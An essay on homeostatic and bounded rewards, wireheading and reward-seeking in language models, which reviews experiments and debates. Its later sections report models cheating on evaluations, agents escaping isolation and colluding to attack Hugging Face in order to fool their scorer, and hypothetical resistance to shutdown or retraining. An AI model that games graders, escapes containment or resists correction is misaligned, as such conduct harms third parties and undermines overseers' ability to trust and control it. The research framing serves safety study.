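Agents predictably helped when they were rewarded for helping. The more useful finding is that knowing about a partner's hunger wasn't enough to make them help. But this finding may depend on the homeostatic reward. The partner's death ended the episode for both agents, so an agent rewarded for staying alive would have had a selfish reason to feed its partner. A homeostatic agent has no such reason, because it loses nothing if the episode ends while it is at its set point.

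### The safety argument for bounded targets

Many arguments about dangerous AI concern agents that maximise something without limit, such as a machine that uses up everything to make paperclips. Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that homeostatic targets would be safer. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips has no reason to make a million, since too many is as bad as too few, and it can stop acting once it has met all its targets.

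Having several targets also discourages extremes. Suppose an agent needs 10 units each of food and water and has ten hours to collect them, at a rate of 2 units of food or 1 unit of water per hour. If it maximises the total collected, it spends all ten hours on food and gets no water. If it minimises the sum of the squared deviations, it spends four hours on food and six on water, ending with 8 units of food and 6 of water. Squaring makes one large deviation worse than several small ones, so extra food can't make up for a lack of water.

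The essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* similarly argues that an agent with a bounded objective has much less incentive to seek power if the objective is relatively easy to achieve. This condition matters because an agent may need a lot of resources to stay reliably at its target. Suppose an agent is at its set point, but its power supply may fail at any step and leave it at a drive of 9 forever. The agent can make this less likely by seizing other supplies. The table shows how much the risk reduces its expected return.

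| Chance of failure per step | Loss with γ = 0.99 | Loss with γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 4.5 |

With γ = 0.99, reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% is worth 3.7, but any further reduction is worth less than 1, so a small penalty would stop the agent from seizing more. The more patient agent still stands to lose 4.5 when the chance is only 0.01%. Its possible gain is bounded, unlike a paperclip maximiser's, but it could still do a lot of damage pursuing it.

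The set point doesn't prevent hoarding either, because it applies to the agent's internal state, not its stores. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that simulated homeostatic agents planned ahead when resources were scarce, apparently by building up stocks. Pihlakas accepts that accumulating money and guarding against future risks can be unbounded goals, but expects that each extra unit will be worth less and that combining these goals with bounded ones will make them safer.

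A useful agent would probably also have a task, and combining task reward with homeostatic reward is difficult. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) proposes subtracting a penalty for internal deviations from the task reward, and suggests that this may stop task success from making up for serious instability. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that. If the penalty is the square of the deviation, a deviation of 9 subtracts only 81, so a task reward of 100 more than makes up for it. The designer would have to cap the task reward or make the penalty rise without limit near dangerous states.

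Pihlakas also thinks that a homeostatic agent would more readily let people change its targets, but this depends on how the agent evaluates the change. If it judges the future by its present target of 100 paperclips, a change to 50 would eventually leave it with a squared deviation of 2,500, so it has a reason to resist. Pihlakas answers that the agent should expect its targets to change and not plan far ahead, though the details still need work.

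The agent would also have to change its behaviour quickly when its target changed, but an ordinary learned policy may need retraining. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* proposes that the agent learn a separate value for each need and sum them with adjustable weights. When the weights change, the new sum is immediately the correct value for a fixed policy, but the best policy may change as well.

### The limit on relief

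Homeostatic reward also limits how much total reward an agent can collect. Undiscounted rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, and drive can't fall below 0. An agent that starts with a drive of 9 can therefore collect at most 9, however long it lives.

The limit on total reward disappears if the designer rewards relief without penalising rising need. An agent at its set point could then let its drive rise to 9, eat until it falls back to 0, and repeat. After ten rounds it would have collected a reward of 90, whereas the full formula would give it 0. A designer makes the same mistake by rewarding a cleaning robot for each mess it removes without penalising it for the messes it makes.

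Metoyer trained 20 agents that got a fixed bonus each time they picked up a key. All of them learned to exploit the bonus by picking up the key about 300 times per episode, for a total reward of about 77. A homeostatic version of the reward, described below, was limited to 0.75.

### Wireheading a bounded reward

Limiting reward removes much of the incentive to exploit it. Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* tests whether this is enough to protect a learning agent. It distinguishes two exploits, farming and wireheading. In farming, the agent repeats a rewarding event in the world, for example by dropping a key to pick it up again. In wireheading, the agent changes the need signal directly, much as Olds's rats used electrodes to raise their reward signal.

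Metoyer used two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success earns a reward of up to 1, with more for finishing sooner. The agents also had "needs" to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew steadily until the agent relieved it. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75.

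Some agents also had a button that set all three needs to zero. Metoyer used PPO to train 20 agents in each condition for 2 million steps, and counted an agent as successful if it solved at least 90% of its episodes near the end of training. For some agents, training used a common setting that rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience to a standard size.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Learning signal rescaled | Successful without button | Successful with button |
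|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The agents with a button didn't press it obsessively. In DoorKey they acted almost at random and pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the condition, compared with 14% for a completely random agent. These presses were enough to keep the average drive below 0.05. The agents usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about 15% of episodes. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, which seems more accurate than saying they learned to wirehead.

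This behaviour wasn't optimal. An agent that fails the task can't earn more than 0.75 in total. Pressing the button once at the start earns 0.75, and reaching the goal after 17 steps, a typical shortest route, adds about 0.83 after discounting. The total is slightly less than the sum because the needs grow a little on the way. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that the best such route always earned at least 1.46 where agents had the button. The best policy was therefore to press once or twice and then solve the task.

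Metoyer suggests that the agents missed this policy because pressing at random already earned nearly all the available relief, and because the frequent small rewards obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with a button reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it. These results fit the explanation, though Metoyer didn't test it directly.

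The proposed remedy is to penalise each button press. In DoorKey, with needs growing at 1/160 and a rescaled signal, 1 of 20 agents succeeded with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 would succeed at 0.1. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the penalty didn't need to be large. But penalising the tampering requires detecting it, and a designer who knew about the button could usually remove it.

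If the designer can do neither, it may be better to leave the needs out. In the same condition, 11 of the 20 agents with only the task reward succeeded, compared with 1 of the 20 with needs and a free button. Curiosity has a similar weakness. Metoyer cites an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave curious agents a noisy television and a way to change the channel. This drastically slowed their learning, although some still learned the task.

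Some agents without a button farmed the key even though it left them worse off. In DoorKey with a rescaled signal, no agent farmed when needs grew at 1/160 per step, 9 of 20 did at 1/40, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. At 1/20, the farmers' total homeostatic reward was about −1.3 to −1.5 per episode, because they neglected their other two needs. This weakens the argument that having several needs discourages extremes, since the extreme behaviour lowered the agents' reward but they continued anyway. No agent farmed when the homeostatic reward was not rescaled, and agents in KeyCorridor stopped farming during training.

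The homeostatic form of the reward didn't help the agents learn either. Agents whose needs grew back at a rate of 1/160 took a median of about 312,000 steps to solve DoorKey for the first time, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs didn't grow back. The benefit probably came from rewarding the agents for the key and the door, which they needed anyway to solve the task. When Metoyer kept only the need for new views, 11 of 20 agents succeeded at the slowest growth rate and none at 1/160, while 17 of 20 succeeded with an ordinary novelty bonus.

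Metoyer tested only two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and didn't vary the algorithm's setting that encourages random actions, although the failing agents acted almost at random. Because of a programming error, agents also got no relief for opening doors during the first episode of each simulation. Metoyer made predictions in advance and reports that 9 of 23 failed, including the prediction that agents would farm in KeyCorridor.

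Metoyer calculated the best routes after the experiments and assumed the agent could see the whole grid, whereas the real agents saw only a 7 × 7 area. The limited view probably doesn't explain the failures, because agents with the same view usually succeeded when they had no button. A different learning algorithm might find the policy of pressing the button once and then solving the task. Repeating the experiment with several algorithms would show how general the problem is.

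## What trained language models pursue

Companies that train language models also write reward functions, but these score the model's text, not the model's own condition. Knowing the reward isn't enough to tell what the trained model pursues, because a model that scores well might be aiming at the reward, at the task the reward was meant to measure, or at neither.

### What training optimises

A language model reads some text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to reduce

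$$L = -\ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

averaged over a vast amount of mostly human writing. This is surprise in Friston's sense. Suppose the text is "the thirsty rat drank the water". If the model gives "water" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that word is 0.69, and if it improves to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. But better prediction is the only way it can reduce the loss. It doesn't choose what to read, so it can't look for predictable text, and the dark room problem doesn't arise.

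Later stages of training use reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, receives a score, and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The score often comes from a second network, trained to predict which of two answers human raters will prefer. Another language model can also grade answers using written guidelines. For programming and mathematics, a program can run tests or compare the answer with a known solution.

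None of these signals is a set point for the system's own state. The thousandth correct program earns as much as the first, whereas a rat soon drinks its fill. The nearest thing to a set point is a penalty that many developers include to stop the model drifting too far from an earlier version of itself:

$$R = r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here r is the score for answer y, π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of that answer under the current and earlier versions of the model, and β sets the size of the penalty. On average, the penalty discourages answers that were improbable under the earlier version and, like the occupancy principle, rewards variety. It gives the model's writing a reference point but creates nothing like hunger, because no quantity runs down while the model is idle.

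A released model usually has fixed weights and receives no reward, so asking what it pursues means asking what goal it has learned, if any, rather than what signal trained it.

### Does reward become the goal?

Some researchers argue that reward shapes a model's behaviour without becoming its goal. A common type of learning algorithm changes the network's weights θ according to

$$\Delta\theta \propto (G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

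where G is the return and b is the return that the algorithm expected. The return only determines how strongly the update reinforces whatever the model just did. The model doesn't need to see it or think about it. A model that wrote a correct program by thinking about the program gets as much reinforcement as one that wrote it by thinking about the grader. Similarly, natural selection favoured rats that left descendants, but what rats want is food.

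On this view, a model also won't start tampering with its reward just because tampering would increase it. Training can't reinforce an action the model has never tried, just as Olds's rats worked for electrical brain stimulation only after they had felt it. And if the model foresees that tampering would change its goals, it has a reason not to try.

Others reply that a capable enough learner will come to aim at reward. An agent that plans by predicting the reward of each action already does. Language models don't necessarily plan this way, but they are trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning starts. They can therefore reason about the grader early in reinforcement learning, and training can reinforce that reasoning if it leads to higher reward.

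Training on varied tasks could make a model more likely to develop a habit of thinking about the grader. Suppose a model starts 1% of its attempts at a task by considering what the grader will reward. These attempts score 0.6 on average and the others score 0.5, so training makes the habit more common. With only one task, the other attempts may improve to 0.6 before the habit has spread far, and training then stops favouring it. With 100 unrelated tasks, practice at one does little to improve skill at the others, but all of them reinforce the habit. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that thinking about the grader improves the score and that the habit carries over between tasks.

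The two sides make different predictions when doing the task correctly doesn't earn the reward. Suppose a model has to sort a list from smallest to largest and learns that, because of a mistake, the grader accepts only the reverse order. A model whose goal is the task will sort the list correctly and lose the reward, while a model whose goal is the reward will sort it from largest to smallest. As long as the grader works properly, the two models behave identically, which is the same identifiability problem described earlier for animals.

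Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives besides reward and the task that would do equally well in training. A model might want high reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward, or a high return for each separate action. These are equivalent if a single undiscounted reward arrives at the end. A model might also want to be deployed, either as an end in itself or to achieve some later aim. Or it might have only a collection of habits that happened to earn reward.

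Redwood Research also describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the model full control of its own training in an isolated container and see whether it gives itself the maximum reward. A model that misbehaves might not be released, so the test can distinguish motives that the faulty grader doesn't.

| What the model pursues | Grader accepts only a wrong answer | Honest offer of maximum reward |
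|---|---|---|
| The intended task | Gives the right answer | Declines |
| Reward for the episode | Gives the wrong answer | Accepts |
| Deployment | Gives the wrong answer if that makes release more likely | Declines |
| Nothing beyond habit | Does what worked in similar cases | Hard to predict |

The test works only if the model believes the offer. Even a reward-seeking model may decline if it expects the developers to interrupt and retrain it. Training a model to pass the test could simply teach it to distrust such offers.

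### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran an experiment close to the example of the faulty grader. They trained models on invented documents that made the models believe the grader rewards behaviour that conflicts with what users or developers want. They then measured how often the models did what they believed the grader rewards, and how often they did what users or developers want.

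The models generally sided with the grader more as reinforcement learning progressed. Højmark and colleagues also trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to exploit flaws in its reward. The average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preferences was 33% for the unmodified model and 86% for this version.

This is better evidence than catching a model exploiting a grader, because the experimenters changed the model's belief about the grader and its behaviour changed too. A fixed habit would have stayed the same. The modified model mainly shows that the method detects reward-seeking where we would expect to find it. The rise during reinforcement learning is more informative about ordinary training, and it suggests that reward can become at least part of what a model aims at.

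The result is consistent with several motives. A model that wants to be deployed would also side with the grader if it thought that high scores led to release. An obedient model might do the same if it took the grader's preferences as the best evidence of what its developers really wanted. The documents should count against obedience because they describe a conflict between the grader and the developers, but a model may not fully believe them. Combining the changed beliefs with a credible honest test could help distinguish wanting reward from wanting deployment.

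### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in tests of its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. For example, the model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

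The estimate depended heavily on how to score these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of what the model can do. But the first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, which shows how poorly a high score can reflect the intended work.

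The cheating fits a model that pursues reward, but it also fits one that repeats particular tricks it has learned, without considering reward. A third possibility is that the model aims to give the user a program that passes its tests and treats the other instructions as less important. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, so some cases may reflect unclear instructions. METR was mainly testing capability and didn't try to establish the motive.

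An experimenter could give the model the same tasks but convince it that nobody will score the result and that a user will rely on the program it writes. A model that cheats only for a score should then stop, while one that has learned a trick should probably keep using it, at least where the task looks familiar.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. But METR would worry if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Redwood Research similarly argues that if developers keep removing models that openly seize reward, they may end up selecting models that give up reward now to get deployed.

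### What the agents in the July incident wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

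Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the required way. They could produce the expected answer by other means, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject the answer, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

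| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, and they found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing.

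The agents seem to have been pursuing a passing score. Their interest in the scorer is hard to explain as simple obedience, because the instructions said that they must solve the task in one particular way, and agents often acknowledged that they were doing something else. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many agents already had the answer, so they were not just looking for that.

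But someone may pursue a passing score because passing was the assignment. Students who cheat in an exam don't necessarily value marks for their own sake. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, so habit could also explain part of the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but might help others, which a purely selfish reward-seeker would not do. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and giving it up would raise the chances of 500 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. By volunteering, the agent loses 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 0.5 between them, so it should volunteer if it gives their success at least 4% as much weight as its own. This resembles the behaviour of the coupled agents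 that fed their partners because they shared part of their partners' drive.

An agent that considers its own task hopeless would lose nothing by volunteering, but it would still need a reason to help. It might value the other agents' success, or it might treat an assignment like a user's instructions. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain either motive.

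### Survival and set points

At least some agents put other agents' progress ahead of continuing their own runs by volunteering for experiments that could end those runs. Agents with a strong goal of staying in operation should have avoided such experiments.

This depends on what counts as the self, though. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, so an agent that aimed to preserve that model might sacrifice a single run, much as a parent may risk its life for its young. But the model's survival depended on OpenAI's staff, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people and mostly aimed to fool the scorer. This counts against a strong goal of protecting the model or getting it deployed, although the investigators can't rule out that they missed clearer cases of hiding from people.

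Behaviour that looks like self-preservation can have other causes. Suppose a model is working through a list of problems, learns that an operator is about to shut it down, and blocks the shutdown. It might value staying on, or it might be trying to finish its assignment, since it can't solve problems after it stops. It might be putting an instruction to finish the list ahead of the shutdown. Or it might be continuing a familiar kind of story, since people have written a lot about machines that resist being switched off. An experimenter could help distinguish these explanations by changing the situation and seeing when the resistance disappears.

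| Reason for resisting shutdown | The list is already finished | The user clearly says to allow shutdown | The wording avoids any hint of familiar stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on is a goal | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Finishing the list is a goal | Allows it | Resists | Resists |
| Following instructions | Allows it | Allows it | Resists |
| Imitating stories | May resist | May resist | Allows it |

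A model could have several of these reasons at once, so the size of each change matters more than whether the resistance disappears. The first test is probably the most useful, because almost any unfinished task gives an agent a reason to keep running.

Simulated worlds have the same problem. If a language model controls a character that eats when it is hungry, the model may be following an instruction to survive or writing what a hungry character would usually do. The hunger is a number in the text, and reducing it does not affect the computer that runs the model. The artificial animals described earlier also had simulated needs, but those needs determined their rewards during training.

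Pihlakas's safety argument for bounded targets applies to language models only if they can keep a quantity at its target instead of maximising it. Suppose a tank starts at its target of 10 units and loses 2 units per turn, and the model can add up to 5. To keep the tank at 10, the model must add 2 each turn. If it has learned to maximise the amount instead, it adds 5 each turn, and the tank holds 40 after ten turns. A long test would be more informative than a short one, because a model might start well and later begin adding as much as possible.

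Success would still not show that the model had its own set point. The experimenter could test for one by changing the instructed target from 10 to 4 halfway through. A model that is following instructions should let the level fall to 4 straight away. If a model understood the new instruction but kept returning to 10, this would be some evidence that it had learned 10 as a goal, though it could also be copying its earlier actions.

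### Varied output and curiosity

In Wijk and colleagues' analysis, 44 of the 100 labelled agents had opportunistic exploration among their motives. Such exploration may not be curiosity, because an agent can try many things without trying to learn anything. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents vary their actions but don't explore out of curiosity.

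Raising a language model's temperature setting makes it choose unlikely actions more often, regardless of how much it could learn from them. For example, if a model gives one action a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25.

A curious agent would choose actions for the information they provide. Suppose exactly one of a machine's eight parts is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. Testing one part gives an average of 0.54 bits of information, while testing four together gives 1 bit. An agent that chooses between these two tests at random picks each half the time, while an information-seeking agent tests four parts together.

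Amayuelas and colleagues set four requirements for a curious agent:

- It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
- It improves these predictions from what it observes during the task.
- It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
- It keeps what it has learned after the original observations have left its context, the text that the model can currently read.

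They add a fifth requirement for open-ended curiosity, which is that the agent decides for itself what to investigate.

Some methods that programmers call curiosity fail the first requirement. One of them, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, rewards a language model for answers with high perplexity, meaning answers to which the model assigns low probability. This is close to the occupancy principle's reward of −ln π(a | s). As with the panel of disconnected buttons, the model can get this reward without learning anything about the world.

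WorldLLM comes much closer. It keeps hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment works, revises them after each round of observations, and chooses actions using rewards based on its predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues judge that it meets all four requirements, although its network never changes. Plain prediction error worked best as the reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate.

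One objection is that an ordinary language model already learns within a conversation. Its predictions improve as it reads more observations, much as they would if it were updating its beliefs. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two requirements, but answer that the model still doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses what it has learned when the observations leave its context. They also cite experiments by Engländer and colleagues in which agents discovered useful information but failed to act on it.

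The point about choosing actions is stronger than the one about memory. The memory requirement seems to concern how useful curiosity is, since a person who can't form lasting memories can still be curious. Amayuelas and colleagues also go too far when they say that prompting can't solve either problem. A user could ask an agent to list its hypotheses, run the most informative test and save the results in a file, which is much like what WorldLLM does. They accept that, for agents whose reasoning happens inside the network, we can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity.

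They propose testing whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are about equally useful for its task. Usefulness has to be held constant because an agent that only wants to repair a machine will also choose informative actions, such as testing four parts at once. A stricter version would wait until the agent has repaired the machine, then offer a free test that shows why the part failed. Choosing that test would resemble the monkeys' preference for information about a drink they couldn't change, if the agent didn't expect a reward for a fuller report.
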